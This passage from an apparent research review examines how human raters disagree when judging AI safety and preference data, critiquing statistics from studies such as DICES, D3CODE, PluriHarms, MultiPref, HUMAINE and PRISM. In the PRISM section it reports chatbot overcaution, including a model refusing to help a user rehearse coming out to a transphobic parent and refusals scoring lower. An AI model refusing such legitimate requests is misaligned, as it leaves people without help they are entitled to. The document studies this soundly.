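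Results on age vary across other datasets, so a trait's importance may depend on the rating task. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) found no large differences between age groups in safety ratings of explicit and violent AI-generated images. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) found that demographic traits were only weakly related to the DICES ratings, but that age in particular was strongly related to ratings of toxic comments.

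### Traits in combination

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) combined DICES-350 with 990 more conversations and with raters in India, for a total of 1,340 conversations and 252 raters. In one conversation, a person suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully answers that it will be there when the person returns. Of the Black raters, 70% called this exchange unsafe, compared with 36% of the White raters.

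If the groups were equal in size, race would account for about 12% of the variance in those answers, a third of the figure in the earlier example of secular and religious raters. Only 23 Black and 25 White raters judged the exchange, and chance alone could produce a gap this large on as many as ten of the 350 conversations, though the history of lynching makes chance a less likely explanation here.

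Homan and colleagues used a Bayesian multilevel model, a kind of mixed model that gives a range of plausible values for each effect. The model included single traits and combinations of race with gender, age or education, because a combination can matter even if neither trait does by itself.

Neither race nor gender had a clear effect alone, but South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call conversations unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely. Younger raters were also more likely to call conversations unsafe. This is compatible with Prabhakaran and colleagues' finding that age made no clear difference, because young people can be stricter on average without agreeing with each other any more closely about which conversations are unsafe.

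Raters varied greatly in strictness, meaning how readily they said "unsafe" in general. In the model without demographic traits, the reported spreads imply that about 32% of the variation lay between conversations and 28% came from differences in strictness. The other 40% included raters' differing reactions to particular conversations, as well as error. Adding race, gender, age, education and their combinations to the model barely reduced the differences in strictness, so these traits explained little of them.

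The model also estimated how each group's ratings changed as conversations got worse. For Indigenous raters, the estimated chance of an "unsafe" rating rose from 20% for conversations that experts considered benign to 53% for extreme ones, while for White raters it rose by 11 points. This is a difference in how people respond to content, so general strictness can't explain it. But only ten raters were Indigenous. Indigenous raters without a college education were an estimated three or so times as likely as comparable White raters to report a problem, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 16 times.

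### Offensive comments in eight regions

Ten people are too few to represent any group. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) reduces this problem by recruiting 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight world regions. Each person scored 35 English social media comments for offensiveness, plus five easy comments that served as an attention check. At least three people from every region scored each of the 4,554 comments. The raters then completed the revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire. GRASP calls the dataset D3, and the dataset's creators later released it as D3CODE.

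On a five-point scale starting at 0, average scores ranged from 0.80 in Oceania and the Sinosphere to 1.19 in the Arab region. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly. Half the raters received a definition of extremely offensive language, which narrowed the regional differences but didn't remove them.

Differences between individual raters explained 39.5% of the variance in the scores, while country explained 2.9% and region another 0.7%. The cross-cultural surveys had suggested that country might explain about 8% of the disagreement in ratings on the most divisive topics. The lower figure here is unsurprising because the comments covered many subjects.

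#### Care and purity

Davani and colleagues then tested whether moral concerns could explain the regional differences. They used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between region and offensiveness passes through a third measure, such as a rater's care score. Of the moral foundations, only care and purity had significant mediating effects. The estimated effects were small, at 0.034 for care and 0.007 for purity in absolute size.

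Individual scores were more informative than national averages. A rater whose care score was one point above the average for their country rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. For purity, the increase was 0.05 points. Neither country average had a significant effect, although 21 countries may be too few to detect one.

Moral foundations research gave more reason to expect differences over purity, since religious groups differ most on it. But many of these comments insult someone, and people who are concerned about hurting others have an obvious reason to object to insults. Purity might matter more for sexual content, but the analysis can't test this because it pooled all the comments.

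People who tend to choose high numbers could give high answers on the questionnaire and also rate comments as more offensive. If this habit fully explained the link between the two, loyalty and authority scores should also have accounted for some of the regional differences. China complicates the findings further, because Chinese raters gave the lowest scores of any country, and in the Sinosphere higher care and purity scores went with lower offensiveness ratings. The main results held when Davani and colleagues left China out.

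Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024), in *D3CODE*, grouped the raters into six clusters with similar moral scores and calculated the GRASP index for each. One cluster reached 1.46, higher than any region, but four were close to 1 and the sixth was 0.75. The highest regional values were for Sub-Saharan Africa (1.36), North America (1.31) and Western Europe (1.22), and no region fell below 1. Grouping raters by moral profile therefore produced one unusually cohesive group but was less reliable overall than grouping them by region.

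#### Which comments divided the regions

D3CODE also found that, of three kinds of comment, regions disagreed most about those that mentioned a religious, sexual or gender group. Davani and colleagues measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the eight regions' majority votes, which averaged 0.47 for these comments. Randomly chosen comments averaged 0.41, even though the selection favoured ones that had divided earlier raters. Comments with moral language averaged 0.31.

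Comments about social groups may have been hard to judge everywhere, rather than exposing differences between cultures. If votes count as 0 or 1 and each region decides by coin flip, the expected average is about 0.46. A regional majority might also rest on only three people, so one careless answer could reverse it.

The examples with the most disagreement are consistent with this explanation. Majorities in the Arab region, Latin America, North America and Oceania found a hostile comment about transgender athletes offensive, while majorities in the other four regions, including Western Europe, did not. Neither survey axis would predict that North America would agree with the Arab region rather than with Western Europe.

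Differences in English fluency may have added more noise. Raters in North America, Oceania and Western Europe said they didn't understand about 6% of comments, compared with 2% in the Sinosphere and Sub-Saharan Africa. Perhaps fluent readers notice when they don't know a slang term, while less fluent readers guess its meaning. All the raters reported good English, but Davani and colleagues did not test it.

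### 150 requests from harmless to harmful

*PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) measured raters' values and examined how they reacted to different kinds of AI request. None of the studies above did both. The researchers took 5,692 prompts from an AI safety benchmark and had a language model write 11 versions of each, from harmless (0.0) to clearly harmful (1.0). In a series about guns, the first prompt asks how to buy one legally. The middle prompt asks how private sales with "no questions asked" work and whether anyone can trace them. The last requests a guide to smuggling and selling illegal guns.

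Li and colleagues selected 150 prompts from more than 62,000 to cover many kinds of harm and human values. They deliberately favoured borderline cases, with 64% of the prompts at levels 0.4 to 0.6 and 2% at the two extremes.

Of 108 Americans recruited online, eight were excluded for failing attention checks. The remaining 100 scored every prompt from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible), imagining that an AI assistant would answer helpfully and accurately. They saw no actual responses.

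The raters also answered questions about ten demographic traits and completed an older moral foundations questionnaire, a short version of Schwartz's value survey, and measures of empathy, intellectual curiosity and familiarity with AI. This produced 21 psychological scores, many of which overlapped. Li and colleagues used factor analysis to combine them into three broader scores:

- **Authority over universalism:** valuing power and authority more than universalism and benevolence.
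- **Prosocial openness:** concern about harm and fairness, empathy, imagination and familiarity with AI.
- **Tradition over stimulation:** valuing tradition, authority and purity more than pleasure and excitement.

Li and colleagues describe these factors as only weakly interpretable. Because the study combined the scores, it has no separate result for purity or care.

### Where disagreement peaked

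The raters agreed about obvious cases. Li and colleagues included six extra prompts as a check, and ratings averaged 92 for the harmful ones and 7 for the benign ones. Raters disagreed most at levels 0.4 to 0.8. One of the most divisive prompts asked which objects academic studies most often mention in cases of self-harm, a question that could come from a nursing student or from someone in danger.

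Part of this peak follows from the scale. If a prompt averages 10 out of 100, the standard deviation of its ratings can't exceed 30, because nobody can score it below 0. If it averages 50, the limit is 50. The result is still useful for forecasting disagreement, which depends on how plainly a request points to harm as well as on its subject. A subject such as self-harm covers harmless, ambiguous and dangerous requests, so the subject alone will miss much of the variation in disagreement.

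### What rater traits explained

Li and colleagues compared sources of variation by fitting several models and reporting R², the share of the variance in ratings that each model explains. They used lasso, a method that drops predictors that add too little.

| Information in the model | R² |
|---|---|
| Prompt features, such as harm level, type of harm and values involved | 0.273 |
| Rater traits | 0.023 |
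| Rater traits and combinations of them | 0.069 |
| Prompt features and rater traits together | 0.307 |

Prompts involving child harm, self-harm or crime received higher ratings, while those involving psychological or social harm received lower ones. Raters who had more experience of online abuse or used social media more often tended to give higher ratings, while more educated, male and liberal raters tended to give lower ones. Some traits also interacted. For example, political differences in ratings were larger among raters who had experienced online abuse.

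The two models that used only traits did not account for how a person's reaction depends on the subject of a prompt, so they could show only that some people give higher scores in general. Liberals' lower ratings, for instance, are a difference in leniency and don't necessarily mean that liberals and conservatives rank the prompts differently.

Even the differences in leniency are uncertain. Ten traits assigned at random would, on average, explain about 10% of the variance in 100 people's average scores. If general strictness accounts for a fifth of the variance in all the ratings, those random traits would explain about 2% of the total, close to the 2.3% that Li and colleagues found with ten significant traits. Their models also had no term for each rater, an omission that Maurer and colleagues found misleading.

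### Which people reacted to which harms

Li and colleagues also tested whether some kinds of content raise one group's ratings more than another's, which is information a forecast needs. They found 21 significant trait-by-topic interactions, and the table lists the most relevant.

| Content | Raters whose scores rose more | Size of coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | Those who value authority over universalism | 0.036 |
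| Sexual content | More religious raters | 0.020 |
| Child harm | White raters | 0.034 |
| Child harm | Straight raters | 0.034 |
| Child harm | Those who value universalism over authority | 0.033 |
| Child harm | More liberal raters | 0.032 |
| Criminal activities | White raters | 0.032 |
| Self-harm | White raters | 0.031 |
| Psychological harm | Younger raters | 0.026 |
| Discrimination | Raters who are not straight | 0.022 |

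All the measures are standardised, so the coefficients are comparable but hard to picture. For example, on a prompt three standard deviations above average for child harm, the interaction raises the score of a liberal one standard deviation to the left of the average rater by 0.19 standard deviations, relative to the score of a conservative one standard deviation to the right. If the standard deviation of the ratings is 30 points, that is about six points out of 100.

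Summing the squares of the 21 coefficients suggests that together they explain roughly 1.3% of the variance, if they don't overlap. Disagreement linked to raters' groups about particular kinds of harm was therefore detectable in this study but small.

Some of the 21 may also be due to chance. The traits and prompt features form more than 800 pairs, and about seven of these would reach the significance level of the link between religion and sexual content (p = 0.009) by chance. The nine strongest interactions, including all four for child harm in the table, had p-values below 0.001, a level that fewer than one pair should reach by chance. Those p-values are probably too low, because this model had no term for each rater either. Shuffling whole rater profiles, as Prabhakaran and colleagues do, would be a better check.

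### Why a small share can hide a sharp split

Li and colleagues built a model from a language model's internal representation of each prompt to estimate the most that a model of this kind could explain from the text. It reached an R² of 0.391, which suggests that about 60% of the variance comes from something other than the prompt, such as leniency, personal taste, group differences or error. Their argument that traits can't explain much because most of the variation lies between prompts is therefore only partly convincing.

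A stronger reason is that R² averages over all prompts. Suppose religious and secular raters split as sharply as in the earlier example on 10 of the 150 prompts and don't differ on the rest. Religion then explains 36% of the disagreement on each of those ten prompts but only 2.4% of the disagreement overall. If religious raters are stricter on five of the ten and more lenient on the other five, a model that uses only traits will estimate no effect of religion.

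Traits such as age and party are also imprecise proxies for experience and belief. Two liberals may disagree about a self-harm prompt because one of them has worked on a crisis line, but a model based on traits would leave that difference unexplained. A low R² for traits therefore doesn't mean that the remaining disagreement is random. Nor does it show that the disagreement is structured, because each person scored each prompt only once. The closest substitute for repeated ratings is to compare how the same rater scored similar prompts, which Ghafouri and colleagues have done to look for inconsistency.

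### How the moral predictions fared

The predictions from moral psychology concerned choices between responses, so ratings of prompts provide only an indirect test.

| Prediction | Evidence from PluriHarms |
|---|---|
| Sexual content divides raters by religion more than by politics | Weak support: religion changed reactions to sexual content, and politics had no significant effect on them |
| Plain physical harm divides groups very little | Evidence against: reactions to child harm varied with race, sexual orientation, politics and values |
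| Cheating divides groups very little | Consistent: no trait significantly changed reactions to prompts about academic and professional integrity |
| Authority, group loyalty and bodily taboos divide raters by politics, religion or class | No direct test |

The results on sexual content support the theory less than they first appear to. The score combining tradition and purity should have predicted reactions to this content, but it had no significant effect. The score contrasting authority with universalism did have a significant effect, so moral values seem to have mattered, though not quite as the theory suggested.

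Politics, race and sexual orientation each had a larger coefficient for child harm than religion had for sexual content. This is a clearer problem, because a simple forecast from moral foundations theory would be that raters agree about harm to children.

Liberals generally gave lower scores than conservatives, but child-harm content raised liberals' scores more. Suppose a conservative gives a fraud prompt 55 and a child-harm prompt 75, while a liberal gives them 50 and 73. The gap between them shrinks from five points to two, so in one sense they agree more about child harm. But the liberal's score rises by 23 points and the conservative's by 20, so after an adjustment for leniency, the liberal puts more weight on child harm.

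Neither race nor sexual orientation had a significant effect on ratings in general, so an interaction involving either one probably does create a gap between groups' ratings. Race appeared in six of the 21 interactions, compared with two each for religion and politics, although none of the predictions from moral psychology gave race a central role.

A possible explanation is that the raters agreed that harming children is wrong but disagreed about which prompts would lead to it. Li and colleagues chose mostly ambiguous requests. If a parent asks how to read a teenager's private messages, one rater may picture a worried parent and another a controlling one, though both raters care about the teenager. Gray and Schein's account of harm allows for such disagreement.

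The harm account also fits some rating gaps that depend on who is harmed. Black raters were more likely to object to the lynching exchange, and raters who were not straight reacted more strongly to discrimination. *Just a strange pic* (2025) found that women gave AI-generated images higher harm scores than men did, and suggests that women and non-White raters may be more sensitive to harm in the kinds of image that more often depict people like them. Forecasts might therefore improve if forecasters considered who a response could hurt and whether the raters include any of those people. White raters' stronger reactions to crime and self-harm don't fit this pattern.

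PluriHarms can't settle these questions with 150 prompts. An even spread over its 16 types of harmful action would give about nine prompts per type, or somewhat more because a prompt can involve several types. A few unusual prompts could produce the whole result for child harm, and a new set might not reproduce it. All the raters lived in the United States, so the study can't test the predictions about countries. It also contains no pairs of political essays or ordinary recipe requests. Its raters may have differed over child harm by only a few points, but the data don't show whether they would have differed less over recipe requests.

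## Choices between responses to everyday requests

In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people in the United States and Britain talked to chatbots about whatever they liked. An AI model classed 71.5% of the conversations as searches for information and 10.5% as requests for personal advice. The most common subjects were health, sport, technology and cooking.

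Research on values and politics predicts hardly any disagreement between groups about responses to everyday requests. That prediction could be right even though individual raters often disagree.

### How often raters split

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) released the individual ratings behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two preference datasets whose prompts come mainly from real users. Earlier releases contained only combined ratings, and HelpSteer2's also left out pairs with high disagreement.

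In MultiPref, four raters compared the two responses in each of about 10,000 pairs. Each rater either called a tie or chose the better response and said whether it was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five raters scored each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues subtracted each rater's score for one response from the same rater's score for the other, which cancels rater leniency. They treated a gap of one point as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

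A pair counted as split if raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 were split. Raters significantly preferred opposite responses in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

Careless choices could produce many of these splits. Suppose one response in every pair is plainly better, and each rater picks the wrong one 10% of the time. Four raters would then disagree on 34% of pairs, and three raters on 27%. Requiring a significant preference would remove some of these cases, but the number of raters still matters and may partly explain why MultiPref has the higher rate. Strong preferences on both sides are harder to attribute to carelessness, although a rater who misreads a response can still feel strongly about it.

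### Ten reasons for a split

Zhang and colleagues read 100 split pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then coded another 50 pairs from each dataset to see whether they agreed with one another. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a pair can have several causes.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% | 356 words or 53 on whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift |
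| Format | 20% | 32% | A numbered list or headings to compare two styles of hot pot |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% | "Pretend you are a postgresql server": describe the server, or act like one |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Two nonsense-verse recipes for refried beans |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat, pitched at different readers |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% | The wrong algorithm for a problem in number theory |
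| One refusal against another | 20% | 0% | Two ways to challenge a loaded question about Latinos |
| Safety | 16% | 0% | Whether to describe ways of physically disciplining a pet |
| Compliance against refusal | 5% | 4% | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government |
| Capabilities | 4% | 4% | Whether to attempt a garbled sum |

Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Disagreements about safety appear only in MultiPref, which takes some of its prompts from a dataset about harmlessness. Even there, raters disagreed more often about how to refuse than about whether to refuse.

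A developer who sent every split pair to an ethics expert would therefore mostly get opinions about length and headings. The most extreme disagreements may be different. Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models to represent disagreement, and used one of them to rank prompts from another collection by how divisive they were. For 21 of the top 50, one response complied with the request and the other refused.

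The coders agreed with each other only moderately, with an alpha of 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2. With so few pairs, a figure of 20% could easily be off by ten points, so the gap between 38% and 44% for length is little evidence of a real difference. HelpSteer2's lack of safety disputes is a more reliable difference, and it probably reflects the prompts rather than the raters.

### A good reason is not a stable preference

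Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from raters' individual preferences rather than their errors. Their coding supports a weaker claim, that a reasonable person could have preferred either response.

In the necklace question, one rater may choose the 53-word answer because she always likes short answers. Another may choose it because he is in a hurry that afternoon, and a third because she thinks this user wants a quick reply. A coder who sees only the two responses would write "length" in all three cases, but only the first rater has a stable preference for short answers.

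The coders also looked only at pairs that had split raters. If 40% of all pairs differ noticeably in length, coders will find a length difference in about 40% of the split pairs even if length had no effect on anyone's choice. Coding a sample of pairs on which raters agreed would show whether length differences are more common among the split pairs.

Rater traits can't settle the matter because Zhang and colleagues did not analyse them, and the datasets' creators collected few. Raters in both projects had to be fluent in English, and HelpSteer2's had to live in the United States. MultiPref also recorded education. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers rated each pair of responses in MultiPref. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared the two groups and found that they favoured much the same qualities in a response,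 though to different degrees, so expertise doesn't seem to give raters opposite preferences.

### Lists, paragraphs and jokes

Following a rater across many choices gives better evidence of their taste. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) did this in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, using the Community Alignment preference dataset and a mixed model that let the effect of each response feature vary by rater.

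Raters differed most over whether a response used paragraphs or bulleted lists, even though the dataset's creators had asked them to start conversations about values. The spread between individuals was 0.42 on the model's scale, almost twice that of the next feature, which was whether a request for a draft got prose or an outline. Most people preferred lists, but the model estimated that 18% preferred paragraphs.

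This taste also carried over from one conversation to another. Movva and colleagues used up to 16 of each rater's conversations to estimate how much that rater liked paragraphs, then used the estimate to predict the rater's choices in the rest. Their measure of predictive accuracy rose by at most 1.1 percentage points. The gain is small, but there would have been none if raters had chosen formats at random.

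Tone is harder to interpret. Informal language and jokes made a response more likely to win on Reddit and on LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots, but less likely to win in two datasets from recruited raters. The raters may have had different tastes, or jokes may suit a Reddit thread better than a conversation about abortion.

*Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) reviews research on how chatbots should communicate and gives some support to the second explanation. In most of the studies, the better setting depended on the request, the situation or what the user already knew. For example, readers new to a topic found plain-language summaries of research easier and more valuable, while readers who knew the topic rated all versions about the same.

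This is a particular problem for MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose raters mostly judged requests that other people had written. One rater may imagine that a teenager asked the question about Schrödinger's cat while another imagines a physics student, so they could choose different explanations even if their tastes are identical. If raters disagree for this reason, adding a line about who is asking would remove much of the disagreement, but it should have little effect on a rater who simply dislikes bullet points.

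### Age and the ranking of chatbots

Petrova and colleagues avoided this problem by having people judge their own conversations. In their HUMAINE study, each participant sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns, then chose an overall winner or called a tie. Participants also compared the models on four narrower qualities, including communication style and "trust, ethics and safety". The study covered 28 models and recruited people by age, ethnicity and politics.

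The researchers ranked the models separately for each group and measured how far each model moved from its overall position. The average shift was 2.8 places across age groups, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. If a group's ranking were unrelated to the overall one, the average shift would be about nine places, so people of different ages still agreed far more than they disagreed. But some models moved a long way, such as Mistral's Magistral Medium, which ranked second among British people aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those aged 55 and over.

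Value surveys gave little reason to expect this, because Hanel and colleagues found that people of different ages answer them in much the same way. None of the forecasts from moral or political psychology relied on age either.

Older and younger people may want different things from the same answer, and they may also ask about different things. If young people ask about programming more often, a model that is good at programming will rank higher among them even if everyone would judge each answer the same way. Because participants chose their own topics, the average shifts could come from either difference or both.

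Older participants were also more likely to call an overall tie. Participants aged 18 to 34 did so 9.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for those aged 55 and over. The gap was larger for task performance, where ties rose from 32% to 39%. For communication style, ties varied little with age, ranging from 17% to 20% across the age groups.

The small shift for politics fits the prediction that party matters little on everyday requests. It is not evidence about party gaps on gun laws, because few of these conversations gave people a reason to disagree about politics. On trust, ethics and safety, 65% of comparisons ended in a tie, compared with 10% on the choice of overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have become similar on these qualities, or that open-ended conversations rarely reveal them. Either way, participants' moral values had little chance to affect their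 choices.

The analysis adds together separate effects for age, ethnicity and politics, so it could miss a preference that only a particular combination of traits produces. Petrova and colleagues checked this for ties. Among Americans, such combinations accounted for 41% of the variation in tie rates between groups defined by age and ethnicity, but no group's tie rate was more than two percentage points from the rate predicted by the separate effects.

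### Small differences that move a ranking

Rank shifts can make groups look more different than they are. For example, a model might win 51.5% of its comparisons among younger people and 48.5% among older people. If neighbouring models in the table are one percentage point apart, it will rank about three places higher with the younger group, even though age would explain only about 0.1% of the variance in individual choices.

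Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, an update covering 51 models and data up to June 2026, shows the same contrast. Age, country, education and ethnicity together explained about 1% of the variation in individuals' judgments, but some models' ranks differed by three or four places between the United States and Britain. For example, DeepSeek's models did better in the United States, and Anthropic's Claude Opus models did better in Britain.

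The 1% refers mainly to the pattern of a person's verdicts, such as whether one model wins on every quality or wins overall despite losing on trust, and it excludes politics. These patterns were fairly stable, as people who produced one were on average 2.7 times as likely as chance to produce it again in another comparison. Like rater leniency, this habit reflects how people fill in the form more than which responses they like. Prolific has not yet asked people to repeat the same comparison.

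Prolific also found that longer responses won slightly less often than shorter ones, after allowing for the overall strength of each model. This near-zero average effect is consistent with the finding that length causes more splits than anything else, because the preferences of people who like detail and people who like brevity can cancel each other out. A developer who saw only the average could not tell whether this had happened or whether hardly anyone cared about length.

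### Advice about ordinary dilemmas

Raters' values should affect their judgments more when the request is for personal advice. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, showed 2,262 everyday dilemmas to a pool of 550 raters, mostly from the United States and Britain. Ten raters judged each dilemma by choosing the better of two actions. In one, a manager whose team is panicking about layoffs asks whether to admit to being just as frightened, and nine of the ten raters preferred that the manager hide the fear. In another, someone has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings, and all ten preferred not booking it.

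Each dilemma set a trait, such as empathy or impulsiveness, against its opposite. Demographic groups chose the trait about equally often. Women favoured the empathetic action 41% of the time and men 43%, and American and English raters both favoured it 42% of the time. One of the larger age differences was also for empathy, at 47% among people aged 18 to 34 and 41% among those aged 45 to 54. That gap explains less than half a percent of the variance in the two groups' choices.

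These results fit the survey finding that people in different countries rank basic values similarly, though agreement is to be expected between countries as alike as the United States and England. The results are also averages over hundreds of dilemmas, so they could hide opposite preferences. For example, younger raters might favour empathy towards colleagues, and older raters empathy towards relatives. The study therefore shows that no group is much more empathetic or impulsive than another in general, but the groups may still give different advice on particular dilemmas.

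### When the task changes

A forecast based on request types assumes that disagreement depends on the request and the responses. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this by changing the task while keeping the material and the raters the same. They gave 33 computer science students 720 prompts from an Anthropic dataset, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. For each prompt, two students scored each response from 1 to 5 and, on a separate occasion, chose between the two responses.

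Overall agreement was similar in the two formats, but raters disagreed about different prompts. The amount of disagreement about a prompt in one format correlated at only 0.2 with the amount in the other. The overlap between the lists of most disputed items was 0.25, where 1 means identical lists and chance would give roughly 0.11.

Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the design of the task matters more than the individual item. An earlier paper, *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), suggests how this could happen. In that study, people's scores and rankings of the same responses sometimes conflicted. Raters mostly explained their scores by what was good about each response and their rankings by differences between responses, such as one sounding "a bit unnatural", so a flaw that hardly affects a score can decide a comparison.

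Unstable judgement could also explain much of the result. A student's scores and choices matched only 60% of the time, and two different students' choices matched 59% of the time. If people's judgements vary that much, the prompts in dispute would change even if the task stayed the same. Students never repeated the same format, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. With only two raters per prompt, one mistake can also create or remove a dispute.

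The requests that divide raters when they score responses may therefore not be the ones that divide them when they choose between responses. It is safer to forecast the average rate of disagreement for a type of request than to forecast which individual requests will cause it.

### Traits that value surveys leave out

For everyday requests, a developer would probably learn more by asking how much raters know about the subject and whether they like detail than by measuring their moral foundations, party or position on the Inglehart–Welzel dimensions. Those measures describe what people think is right or want from society, which reveals little about whether they want headings in a comparison of hot pots. Psychologists also measure need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy thinking, which *Why Bother Me Again?* links to preferences about response length.

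To test whether such tastes explain the splits in datasets like MultiPref, researchers could first ask raters to choose between versions of the same answer that differ only in length or layout. If those choices predict which side a rater takes in the main task, the disagreement is systematic. Otherwise, the coders have probably found plausible reasons for choices that raters made on the spot.

Testing the effect of age requires a different study, in which younger and older raters judge the same requests and responses. If the gap between them disappears, the HUMAINE result came from differences in what the two groups asked about. If it remains, raters' age is worth recording even for everyday requests, such as one for a soup recipe.

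## Choices between responses to value-laden requests

The everyday datasets mostly contain requests for things like recipes and product comparisons. Four other projects deliberately sought contested requests, and together they collected judgements from about 20,000 people on subjects such as religion, abortion and family duty.

### One rater for each prompt

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, surveyed 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries, most of whom then talked to chatbots. The researchers asked each person to hold six conversations: two on any topic, two on a topic that reflected their values, and two on a topic that people in their community or country would disagree about. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100.

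The instructions changed what people talked about. When they could choose freely, they asked more often about popular culture, recipes and travel. When asked to talk about values, they discussed relationships, job searches and religion, and when asked for controversy, abortion, gender identity and the Israel–Palestine conflict.

Participants' backgrounds were also linked to the topics they raised. After allowing for the type of conversation, 11% of the links between a trait and a topic passed a significance threshold that only 1% should pass by chance. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did. Older people raised elections and travel more often than younger people did, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region did.

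These figures show what people want to discuss, but not how they disagree about an answer, because participants wrote their own prompts and each prompt had only one rater. For example, a Catholic who asks about abortion and an atheist who asks about job interviews never judge the same response.

Kirk and colleagues found 40 cases in which two or more people scored an identical answer to an identical prompt, and the highest and lowest scores were 35 points apart on average. The examples suggest that values had little to do with these gaps. When three people asked whether God exists and a model answered "yes", they gave it 71, 17 and 17. When three people typed "Hello" and received the same greeting, they gave it 24, 100 and 1. People who happened to score the same answer twice usually gave it similar scores, but differences in leniency between raters could produce gaps like these on any subject.

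Kirk and colleagues also ranked the models separately for different groups. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven places in Africa. However, random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings, and most regions in the dataset contain only a few countries.

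As in the HUMAINE study, the topics people chose could also explain some of these moves. The small model Zephyr did well in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the reverse.

Refusals may partly explain that contrast. After adjusting for features such as length and formatting, Kirk and colleagues found that refusals scored about nine points lower than other answers. They also found that when at least one model refused, participants chose a model that had not refused 73% of the time. The second finding is weak evidence of a preference, because someone picking at random from four answers, one of them a refusal, would avoid the refusal 75% of the time.

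### What people ask for and what they reward

Before the conversations, participants wrote a few sentences about how a chatbot should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted these 1,500 answers by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness appeared in 49% of them, and no other value reached 25%.

People meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted expert consensus, some wanted all sides of a question, and some wanted unpopular facts they believed chatbots were hiding. These people would choose different responses to a request about vaccines, for example. One participant who asked about the safety of COVID vaccines dismissed the factually correct replies as propaganda.

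Two features drew open disagreement among the people who mentioned them:

| Feature | Participants who mentioned it | Wanted it | Had mixed feelings | Rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like behaviour | 15% | 57% | 10% | 33% |
| Limits on what a chatbot will say | 11% | 65% | 11% | 23% |

Supporters of limits wanted to prevent harm, while opponents complained of censorship. One participant said they were frustrated when a chatbot refused to help them rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent.

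Some wishes varied by group. People with graduate degrees were about 11 percentage points more likely to ask for truthfulness and 11 points less likely to ask for politeness. Latin Americans were 13 points less likely to ask for truthfulness. Among people who mentioned limits, men were less likely to favour them, but this gap was significant only when Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale counted mixed feelings as opposition. They had no hypotheses in advance and describe the comparisons as exploratory. Some people who didn't mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted.

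What people say they want from a response can be a poor guide to which one they choose. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked a random sample of 50 conversations and found 12 answers that made factual claims. Nine of those answers contained errors, and in two cases the participant had chosen the answer with the most mistakes.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined the link between raters' wishes and their choices across PRISM. It compared the scores that each person gave to different answers to the same prompt, which removes differences in rater leniency. Length had the strongest effect. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.6 points higher, and the effect was even larger in controversial conversations. Kirk and colleagues had told the models to keep their answers to about 50 words, so a slightly longer answer may have been the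 only one with room for an argument.

Chen and colleagues also had participants' ratings of how much they valued each of seven qualities, such as factuality, safety and the inclusion of several viewpoints. Participants who valued a quality more did not, on average, give more credit for the textual features used to represent it, but they did give somewhat higher scores to models that other participants considered strong on that quality. People who say they value hearing several viewpoints may therefore mean it, even if counting phrases that introduce viewpoints doesn't reveal this preference.

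In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) looked only at the conversations about values and controversies. They used a language model to classify the reasons in participants' written feedback. Agreement with the person's values was mentioned in 11.4% of the feedback, compared with 55.7% for helpfulness and 29.5% for factuality.

Yao and colleagues divided pairs of chosen and rejected answers into four equal groups, from the most similar in the values they expressed to the most different. People mentioned values in their feedback in 5.7%, 15.5%, 13.9% and 10.4% of cases respectively. If values often decided these choices, people should have mentioned them more when the answers' values differed more, but there was no steady increase.

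The 11.4% probably understates the role of values. Participants were free to write about any part of the conversation, and a person may call an answer helpful because it takes their side. PRISM participants also rated how important various reasons were to their choice. Reflecting their values averaged 67 out of 100 and helpfulness averaged 83, although participants could skip a reason that didn't apply. Values therefore seem to matter less than usefulness even on contested subjects, but the gap is smaller than the written feedback suggests.

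### When every response takes the same side

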